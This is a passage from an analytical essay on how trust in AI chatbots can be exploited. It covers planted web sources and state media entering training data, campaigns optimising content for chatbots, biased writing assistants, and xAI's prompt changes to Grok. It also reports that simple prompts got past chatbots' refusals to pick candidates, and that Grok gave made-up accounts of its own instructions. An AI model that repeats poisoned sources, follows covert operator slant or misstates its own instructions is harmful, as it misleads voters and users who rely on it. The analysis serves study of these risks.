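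This result may differ from the preference for algorithms that Logg and colleagues found because participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* knew only where the advice came from, whereas those in *Algorithm Aversion* had also seen the algorithm fail. People may start with high expectations of machines and trust them much less after seeing them fall short.

If people become averse to automated systems after seeing them make mistakes, the effect on chatbot users depends on whether they discover the mistakes. A driver soon learns that a navigation app has sent her to the wrong street. Somebody who repeats a chatbot's wrong figure at dinner may never learn that it was wrong, and so has no reason to trust the chatbot less. The puzzle experiments partly support this, since participants who received feedback rejected more than twice as many wrong answers. But they also accepted slightly more right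 answers, which looks more like better judgement than a general aversion to AI.

Preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Reliance may be lower in ordinary practice than in experiments that plant errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, that automated readings of heart traces produced. That is far below the rates in the puzzle experiments, although one in ten patients in the study received unnecessary drugs. Clinicians can look at the trace themselves, so the automated reading is easier to check than many chatbot answers.

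*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of a patient with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But this does not show that they would have caught its mistakes. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors, the notes would look alike however much the doctors relied on it.

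### Distrusting AI and following it anyway

People can say they distrust AI and still do what it recommends. In the military field study, participants who agreed with the robot's advice often gave their own reasons and refused to credit the machine. In the drone experiment, laboratory participants who changed their answers to match the robot were no more confident afterwards (48%) than they had been before (49%).

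Lee and See's distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour, helps explain why people rely too much on automated output. Reliance depends on a person's workload and confidence in her own judgement as well as on trust. Someone who gives a chatbot a 60% chance of being right doesn't trust it much, but she will follow it if she gives her own guess only a 50% chance and has no time to look further.

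Trust can also differ from one task to another. A survey question about "AI" may make someone think of deepfakes, job losses or the companies that build it, while her own daily use is for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. She can trust the formulas it gives her without contradicting her distrust of the industry. Murray quotes Holbrook warning of the opposite habit, where people see AI do something amazing in one field and assume it will be amazing in another.

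General attitudes toward AI can help predict who will overrely on it. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people who expressed more trust in AI were more likely to follow it, and in the first they were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. But they completed the questionnaire after the puzzles, so the experience may have affected their responses. Reporting distrust in a survey also does not show that someone checks AI's answers, because people can doubt AI in general without knowing which answers are wrong.

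### When relying on AI is reasonable

A high over-reliance rate is not always a sign of bad judgement. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a model's answers to difficult multiple-choice questions, then let them choose their own. When participants chose a different answer, they did slightly worse than if they had accepted the model's. They were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

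The puzzle experiment also looks different when one considers all the answers together. If r is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, its users' average accuracy should be:

Average accuracy = 31.5% + r × (71.0% − 31.5%)

With an AI that is right half the time, users would solve about 51% of the puzzles, more than the 45.8% that people managed alone. They would break even with an AI that is right only 36% of the time. With one that is right 80% of the time, they would solve about 63%. This assumes that people would treat a better or worse AI the same way, but it shows that somebody who accepts most wrong answers can still gain from the system overall.

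How much people gain from automated advice depends on how accurate they are without it. Participants in the laboratory drone experiment were right 72.1% of the time on their own, so following random advice could only lower their accuracy.

Whether to check an answer is a separate decision, and depends on the cost of a mistake:

Checking pays if chance of error × cost of error > cost of checking

Suppose an assistant's mistake would waste an hour, and a five-minute check would always catch it. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, skipping the check wastes three minutes on average, so skipping is reasonable. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the average rises to 12 minutes, so checking is worthwhile.

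This rule fits political questions poorly because most of the harm from an error falls on people other than the one deciding whether to check. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may harm a patient and face the consequences, but a voter who accepts a wrong claim about a candidate loses almost nothing, since one vote rarely decides an election. The same error repeated to a million users could matter a great deal.

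A good average record can also mislead when errors are concentrated in some topics. An assistant that is right 95% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time about recipes and 70% of the time about local judges, and a user who has mostly asked about recipes will trust its answers about judges too much. The record is even less useful if someone introduces errors deliberately, because they can target the answers about judges and keep the recipes accurate.

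## How misplaced trust is exploited

Anyone who can change an assistant's answers on one subject benefits from the trust it has earned on other subjects. Users are unlikely to detect the change from the assistant's average accuracy.

Suppose the voter in Florida asks her assistant 1,000 questions in a year, ten of them about a local judicial race. The assistant gets all ten wrong because someone has published false material about the candidates.

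| Questions | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judicial race | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Everything else | 990 | 941 | 941 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 (95.0%) | 941 (94.1%) |

The assistant's overall accuracy has barely changed. If she judges its answers about the judicial race by its average record, she expects nine or ten of them to be right, but none are. An auditor who checked 100 of her questions, chosen at random, would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none about the race.

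The assistant's operator could slant its answers directly, but people with no control over the assistant can also slant them by publishing text for it to find.

### Planted sources

Most chatbots now search the web when asked about current events and write their answers from the pages they find. They also learned from web text during training. A planted page can affect a search-based answer almost at once. Planted text that gets into training data takes much longer to have an effect, but it leaves no link for the user to inspect.

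The best-known suspected attempt is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that its 150 or so sites only republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that it was aimed at chatbots more than at people. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

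Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues doubted that the network had caused this. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had not separated answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test from Manchester and Bern, putting each of 13 prompts to four chatbots four times in each city.

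Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The type of prompt made a large difference:

| Prompts | Number | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 20 |
| Well-known falsehoods that reliable outlets had debunked | 3 | 0 |

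Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject has to use whatever it finds. On this view the main problem is the shortage of good information, and Russian manipulation of AI, often called "grooming", is a minor one.

But the two explanations are compatible. Anyone who invents a story also creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has covered an event that never happened. Until a fact-checker notices, the inventor's pages may be the only ones on the subject. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially, and Lawfare describes how stories from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 pass through so many fringe outlets that they end up in search results. The study does count against the idea that volume alone is enough, since Pravda's millions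 of articles did not get it cited on subjects that reliable outlets had covered well.

*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) gives an example of an invented story filling an information void. A Russian operation that impersonates credible sources claimed that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying each month while trying to cross the Tisza river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Eleven Pravda sites carried the claim. When NewsGuard asked about it in April 2026, Claude confirmed it and linked to Pravda's Slovak site and to an article from the Russian state outlet RT. The RT article did not contain that figure but reported 45 deaths in the river in total, which was accurate when it was published in 2024. A user who saw the two links would probably have assumed that both sources supported the claim.

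In that audit, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to prompts written like those of ordinary users. A year earlier, it had given false information in 3 of 45 answers. NewsGuard presents this as a sharp decline in performance, but the difference could easily be chance, since 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

Exposing a network like Pravda may help it. Marc Faddoul, director of the audit group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles criticising the Pravda sites could push them up the search results by linking to them, because search engines treat links to a page as a sign of its importance.

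### The newest tests

The best-documented recent test is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They asked six popular chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

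The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots left a story entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's did not. Google objected that such questions are rare, and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context and links.

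The results are close to those of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), in which 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Both rates are far above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, probably in part because the later tests focused on recent stories, about which reliable outlets had written less. Chatbots had also stopped declining NewsGuard's questions by August 2025, when they repeated falsehoods in more than a third of their answers, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

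One story appears in both the April audit of Claude and NPR's test. A fake video with the logo of the French magazine Le Point claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Pravda's French site repeated the claim, and Claude's answer to NewsGuard then attributed it to Le Point, as did Meta AI's answer in July. Meta AI's answer included a warning that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. People who accept a fluent opening without checking it are unlikely to read that far.

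Citations offer less protection than they seem to. According to NPR, research from Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of those claims merely lacked a citation, but a user who doesn't open the links can't tell which ones.

All these rates describe what happens when somebody asks about a falsehood the testers chose. They do not show how many people ask such questions, and Alyukov and colleagues think few do. A planted story is most useful to a propagandist if it is already circulating elsewhere, because people then have a reason to ask a chatbot about it.

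### State media in training data

Governments have also influenced chatbots without trying to, according to Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. Their paper in *Nature* follows Chinese state media from the web into models' answers:

1. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text used for training models, for long passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.
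2. They gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of this material. The models completed 3% to 10% of them correctly, which suggests that they had seen the phrases in training.
3. They trained an open-weight model, Llama 2, on additional documents. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.
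4. They asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Human judges who did not know which was which rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons.

Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government when asked in the local language.

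None of these findings is conclusive on its own, as the researchers acknowledge. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China than people who write in English, whether or not the state influences them. The training experiment partly addresses this objection, because unscripted news about similar events shifted the model less than scripted news did. But a small model that has just been trained on thousands of state articles is only a rough approximation of a commercial model trained on those articles among billions of other documents.

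The commercial models in the main study date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete the state-media phrases substantially more often.

The language of a question affects search-based answers too. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that 16.7% of AI systems' citations of a country's news outlets went to state-controlled media when the question was in that country's language, compared with 6.0% when it was in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English. In languages with little other text online, governments can supply much of the text a model learns from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in one such language, Uyghur.

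Tests in English, including NPR's, therefore probably understate the problem for people who use other languages. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, because the Chinese state was writing for human readers. Now that governments can see the effect, they have a reason to pursue it. Readers of an official newspaper know whose views they are getting, but they may not when a chatbot repeats those views in a neutral tone.

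### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Political candidates already publish material meant to influence chatbots' answers, mostly in the open. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. When somebody asked a chatbot whom to support in the primary, it recommended Lloyd's opponent and mentioned her focus on small businesses. Lloyd also wanted to help small businesses, but chatbots had found little about this online. After he published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, the chatbot leaned towards him.

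Lloyd was following advice from CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund. It sends chatbots questions that voters might ask, compares the candidates' standing and recommends changes to their websites and other public material. CampSight is presented to campaigns as a way to reach people "with information they trust", unlike the advertisements voters try to block. Much of that trust is in the chatbot, although the candidate may have written the information.

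A planted fact can reach voters quickly. Caucus AI, a company in the same business, found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer. It also asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, and all three repeated her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom."

Some proposals go well beyond correcting a website. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes a pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The consultancy Visigent proposed to create hundreds of policy pages and citations, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and post on Reddit, which it said carried disproportionate weight. It would then track the chatbots' answers and revise the material until they reflected Minogue's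 platform. The report does not establish whether his campaign accepted.

People disagree about how well this works. Jordan Haines, the chief technology officer of Run for Something, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told the Times that the process is very difficult to control because models are unpredictable and keep changing. Haines has a service to promote, and Lloyd's case is only an anecdote. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so comparing one answer from before a change with one from after it cannot show that the change caused the difference.

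Lloyd's success is still plausible, because few other people had written about him. There are thousands of articles about a presidential candidate, but a single page may be most of what a chatbot can find about a candidate for a state legislature. Voters also want a chatbot's help most in races like these. Estimates of how many people ask for it vary widely. Caucus AI estimates that at least 16 million voters get election information from AI, while Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that a quarter of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate, which would be about 60 million people.

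Much of this work is harmless, and some is useful. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI answers to questions about the vote were inaccurate, and that some chatbots invented scandals. A candidate who publishes an accurate page helps correct such mistakes. Paid placements on apparently independent sites can mislead voters if they hide who paid, because a chatbot may then present a campaign's claims as the view of several sources.

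Reliable publishers may be making it easier for less reliable ones to influence AI chatbots. In 2024, NewsGuard found that 67% of top news sites asked AI chatbots not to access them. The public-affairs firm Dewey Square reported in February 2026 that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual sites had.

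### Writing assistants and summaries

A biased answer can influence people when they are asking for help with a practical task, such as writing an email or deciding what to buy. They are judging whether the text is useful and may not think of it as an argument.

For the 2023 paper *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had also moved towards it.

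Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, with more than 2,500 participants and topics such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice that it was biased. Warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. Suggestions that appeared during writing influenced participants more than reading similar points as a fixed text did, so the content of the arguments cannot fully explain the effect.

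*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people who write alone search their memories for something to say, while people who write with an assistant that offers opinions mostly evaluate and build on what it presents. Someone who would have thought of her own objection to standardised tests may instead spend the time improving a suggested sentence in favour of the tests, and then remember having written it.

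In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's political bias affects people's decisions. The 299 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a chatbot that either had no political instruction or had a hidden instruction to respond as a radical Democrat or Republican. They gave their opinions on obscure policies and, in another task, played a mayor dividing money among services such as education and public safety. Participants who talked to a biased chatbot shifted their opinions and budgets towards its politics, even when they supported the other party. Those who said they knew more about AI shifted somewhat less.

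The obscure topics probably made participants easier to influence. The chatbot was also free to argue, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of trust in its help from that of ordinary persuasion. But mayors and voters often have to make decisions on topics they know little about.

Summaries can shift opinion without making an argument or containing a hidden instruction. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study by Abeer Alessa and colleagues in which models' summaries of product reviews changed the reviews' sentiment 26.5% of the time. One cause is that a model may rely on the beginning of a text and leave out later reservations. The researchers also had 70 people read either reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. People said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary, compared with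 52% after reading an original review.

In its announcement, the university calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62% more likely. The gap overstates the effect of a typical summary, because the researchers chose examples in which the framing had changed drastically. If the 26.5% of summaries that changed the sentiment all had this effect and the rest had none, the average effect would be about 8 points (0.265 × 32). The models were also small or old, and participants said what they would buy but spent no money.

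Nobody had told these models to sell headsets, but a company could, and the resulting summary would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. As in the earlier tests with institutional goals, a customer who compared the summary with the reviews might find nothing false or missing.

### Chatbots as referees

People also use a chatbot's reputation to win arguments. On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and everyone following the dispute can see the reply. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted about 1.67 million such fact-checking requests in English to Grok and a similar bot from the search company Perplexity between February and September 2025.

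The bots were not consistent enough to settle disputes reliably. When both rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers in 54.5% of cases. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, which suggests that many of the posts were hard to judge.

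The risk is especially high during breaking news, when people most want a verdict but nobody has established the facts yet. NewsGuard describes chatbots as "unintentional amplifiers of false claims" and gives the example of a claim that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown to Iran. The claim rested on a screenshot from a flight-tracking site, but the site's history showed that none of the flights had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. A chatbot that relied on posts about the screenshot would have missed this.

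Chatbots are also unreliable at assessing some of the evidence people show them. In another NewsGuard test, three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos made with OpenAI's video generator Sora in 78% to 95% of prompts. One of the three was ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes.

A propagandist does not need the chatbot to be wrong often, because he can choose which answer to publish. Suppose a chatbot wrongly confirms a claim 5% of the time. Someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one confirmation:

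Chance of at least one false confirmation = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

He can then post a screenshot of that answer and leave out the others. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, three of the chatbots rarely changed their answer to a repeated question, while Gemini's answers differed in 17% of comparisons. Changing the wording is another way to get a convenient verdict. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that the credibility of the sources a chatbot cited depended slightly on whether the user wrote as a fact-checker or as someone who believed the claim.

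Soon after ChatGPT's release, NewsGuard reported that Russian state media had cited the chatbot's supposed answers as evidence for false claims. Screenshots of such answers are easy to fake, so the chatbot may never have produced them.

Public fact-checks by chatbots can also do good. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that these fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional ones typically do. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Grok's owner is politically outspoken, so some people evidently trust a fact-checker less when they think it is partisan.

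### Whether trust makes arguments more persuasive

Being persuaded by a chatbot's argument is different from accepting its answer on trust, so the fact that chatbots persuade people doesn't by itself show that people trust machines too much. If an assistant tells a voter what a basic income would cost and gives no source, her only reason to believe the figure is her trust in the assistant. If it argues that people in pilot schemes kept working, she has a reason she can weigh, and she might find the same reason convincing in a newspaper or from her brother.

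Experiments that change only the apparent source of an argument can help separate the effect of the source from the effect of the argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no detectable difference to how far opinions moved.

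In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs...* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues had a model argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The conversations reduced people's confidence in the belief about as much when the researchers presented the model as a human expert as when they presented it as an AI. Chen and colleagues also found no effect of the label in their immigration experiment, though Tomaino found that people yielded more easily to an AI on less political subjects.

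These results are evidence against the idea that people treat machines as uniquely authoritative in political arguments. Trust could still affect persuasion, though. In two of the experiments, the alternative to the AI was a human expert, whom people also tend to trust. If participants trusted both equally, the labels would make no difference even if trust strongly affected persuasion.

A better test lowers people's trust in the chatbot without changing its arguments, as Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison did in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception the participants held, which ChatGPT tried to correct. Telling participants beforehand, in a short message, that the model was biased against their own party reduced persuasion by 28%. These participants also argued back more and were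 less receptive.

Trust in the chatbot's neutrality contributes to persuasion, but most of the effect remained after the warning. Even the 28% reduction may not be entirely due to lost trust, since telling people that a machine opposes their party could also make them want to defend their party. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* likewise found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. People's beliefs about a persuader's motives seem to matter more than whether they think it is a machine. Still, chatbots moved opposing voters in the election experiments, even though participants knew the chatbots' purpose.

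Trust may also affect how persuasive an argument is by changing which of its facts people accept. People can judge whether a chatbot's claims support its conclusion, but they have to take most of the claims on trust. A warning about bias might make them doubt a few claims and accept the rest. This would explain why a chatbot is less persuasive, but still persuasive, when people suspect a slant.

None of these experiments varies how people came to trust the assistant. They give people a label or a warning, whereas a regular user has had months of useful answers. A more direct test would give some people an assistant that had served them well for weeks and others an unfamiliar one, then have both assistants argue the same slanted case. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports overtrust as the main reason people accept planted facts, but only as part of the reason they change their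 minds in an argument.

A false figure about a local judge depends almost entirely on the reputation of the AI assistant that gives it, so it loses its force once users learn to check such answers. By contrast, a well-argued case for the judge's opponent would keep much of its force even if readers knew that a campaign had supplied it.

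## How control of AI systems can concentrate influence

A campaign that wants a chatbot to repeat its claims has to publish pages and hope that the chatbot finds them. The company that runs the chatbot can change the answers itself, and one change can reach every user the same day. It has six levers for this, though it shares control of some of them:

| Lever | Who controls it | Whom one change affects | What outsiders can see |
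|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and indirectly anyone who publishes a great deal of text | Users of every product built on the model | Very little, since developers rarely publish the data |
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model | Users of every product built on that version | Only the changed answers |
| System prompt | The company running the product | All users of that product, almost at once | Nothing, unless the company publishes the prompt or somebody extracts it |
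| Retrieved sources | The company running the search, and partly the owners of websites | Users whose questions need a search | The links, but not why the system chose them |
| Refusals | The developer and the company running the product | Users who ask about the subject | The refusal, but often not the reason |
| Default suggestions | The company running the product | Everyone who opens the app | The suggestions, which look like a convenience |

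A company that builds a model and also sells the chatbot, as OpenAI and xAI do, controls all six. A firm that pays to use another company's model controls little beyond the last four. The market is therefore less varied than it looks. If fifty apps run on one model, a change in its post-training affects the users of all fifty, although each app's own prompt can partly counteract it.

Default suggestions affect what people ask an AI system without changing how it answers. The basic-income experiment used them to steer people towards economics.

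### What xAI did to Grok

Grok is the best-documented case of a company changing a chatbot's politics, because it replies publicly on X and its owner, Elon Musk, publicly complains about the replies. In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's system prompt had stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI soon reversed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

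On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling people about a "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what they had asked. One user posted a picture of a dog and got a long reply about the killing of white farmers. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had told it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as admitting that somebody had circumvented its review process for such changes. xAI promised tighter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and IT-Online reports that it also promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

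The next day Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. xAI did not say whether the two were connected.

The changes that summer were company policy. In June, after a user complained about Grok's answer on political violence, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By early July, as Fortune (2025) reported, Grok's prompt included an instruction to assume that some information from the media was biased, and Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Another new line in the prompt encouraged "politically incorrect" answers. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised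 and temporarily withdrew the line about "politically incorrect" answers.

The New York Times measured the effect of xAI's prompts by asking Grok 41 questions from an opinion survey under the prompts used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that in May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the July 6 prompt, it named the left. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

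### Telling steering from accident

An AI model may give a slanted answer because its operator wants it to, because of a mistake, or because of the text it was trained on. Investigators can rarely tell which from the answer alone, so they need other evidence.

If a bias appears overnight in a model that nobody has retrained, it did not come from the training data. The most useful evidence comes from changing one factor while keeping the others the same. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the editorial prompt. On the Times questions, it was much more neutral than the version with the prompt, and about as neutral as ChatGPT or Gemini. The prompt, which xAI chose, therefore caused most of the difference.

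A chatbot's own account is much weaker evidence. SpaceDaily quotes a Grok reply stating that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide", while eWeek quotes a later reply denying any such programming. Each reply may have matched the prompt in use at the time, but a model can also generate a plausible, made-up reason for what it has just written.

By these tests, somebody at xAI steered Grok on purpose in May 2025, because an instruction about South African politics does not get into a prompt by accident. It is not known whether anyone senior approved it. If xAI's account is right, the company did not intend the change, but this is only partly reassuring because it means one employee could alter what Grok told everyone on X. The replies about dogs and baseball were probably a mistake in carrying out the instruction, and they are the reason people noticed it.

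xAI could also influence Grok's answers by means other than the prompt. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok still avoided its old criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI had withdrawn the February instruction and said the prompt had not changed since. Post-training could explain this, as could a change in the posts and articles that Grok retrieved. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

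A model can also favour its owner without being told to. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports the company's explanation that when people asked what Grok "thought", the model inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. xAI then added an instruction to reason independently of both. Whether or not this explanation is right, users received Musk's views. It is plausible, since a model with information about its maker may well draw on the maker's views when it has to produce an opinion.

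### Chinese models

Chinese rules that took effect in 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and their answers were shorter and contained more errors. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

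Favourable answers alone would not prove steering. Waight and colleagues found that Western companies' models also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, apparently because their training data included state media. Refusals are better evidence, because training on thousands of official articles about a subject should make a model repeat the official line, and there is no obvious reason it would make the model refuse to discuss the subject. When a model discusses most of history freely but declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, somebody has probably trained it to refuse or set up a filter.

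### Two models and 479 elections

The causes are much harder to separate in a test that Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran before the 2026 midterms. On October 21, it asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives figures from which the full breakdown follows:

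| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT chose Democrats in 75% of all its answers and Grok chose Republicans in 66%, counting refusals as answers. News reports gave the higher figures of 97% and 92%, which exclude refusals.

GPT's and Grok's picks hardly followed local opinion. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 races in heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 races in heavily Democratic ones. But because the models had to choose a candidate, their picks show only which party they favored, not how strongly. A model with a very slight lean could pick the same party every time, just as a model with a heavy lean could.

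Retrieved sources may explain part of Grok's result. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because this version changed two things, it doesn't show that search was responsible. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the researchers noticed extra instructions, invisible to the person asking, in some of the Grok requests. Hidden prompts, search results and training are all possible causes, and nothing published so far establishes how much each contributed.

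OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the interface for software developers and not ChatGPT, which declined to choose, as did the Grok app. This is a fair point about what most voters see. However, Parikh told reporters that simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced largely the same picks (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). Parikh worries more that the same leaning could affect responses to less direct questions that the apps would answer, such as which issues matter most in an election.

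### Whether control amounts to influence

The case for worrying about operators rests on five premises:

1. A few operators serve very many people.
2. They can change answers centrally and cheaply.
3. Users seldom check the answers.
4. Changed answers change beliefs.
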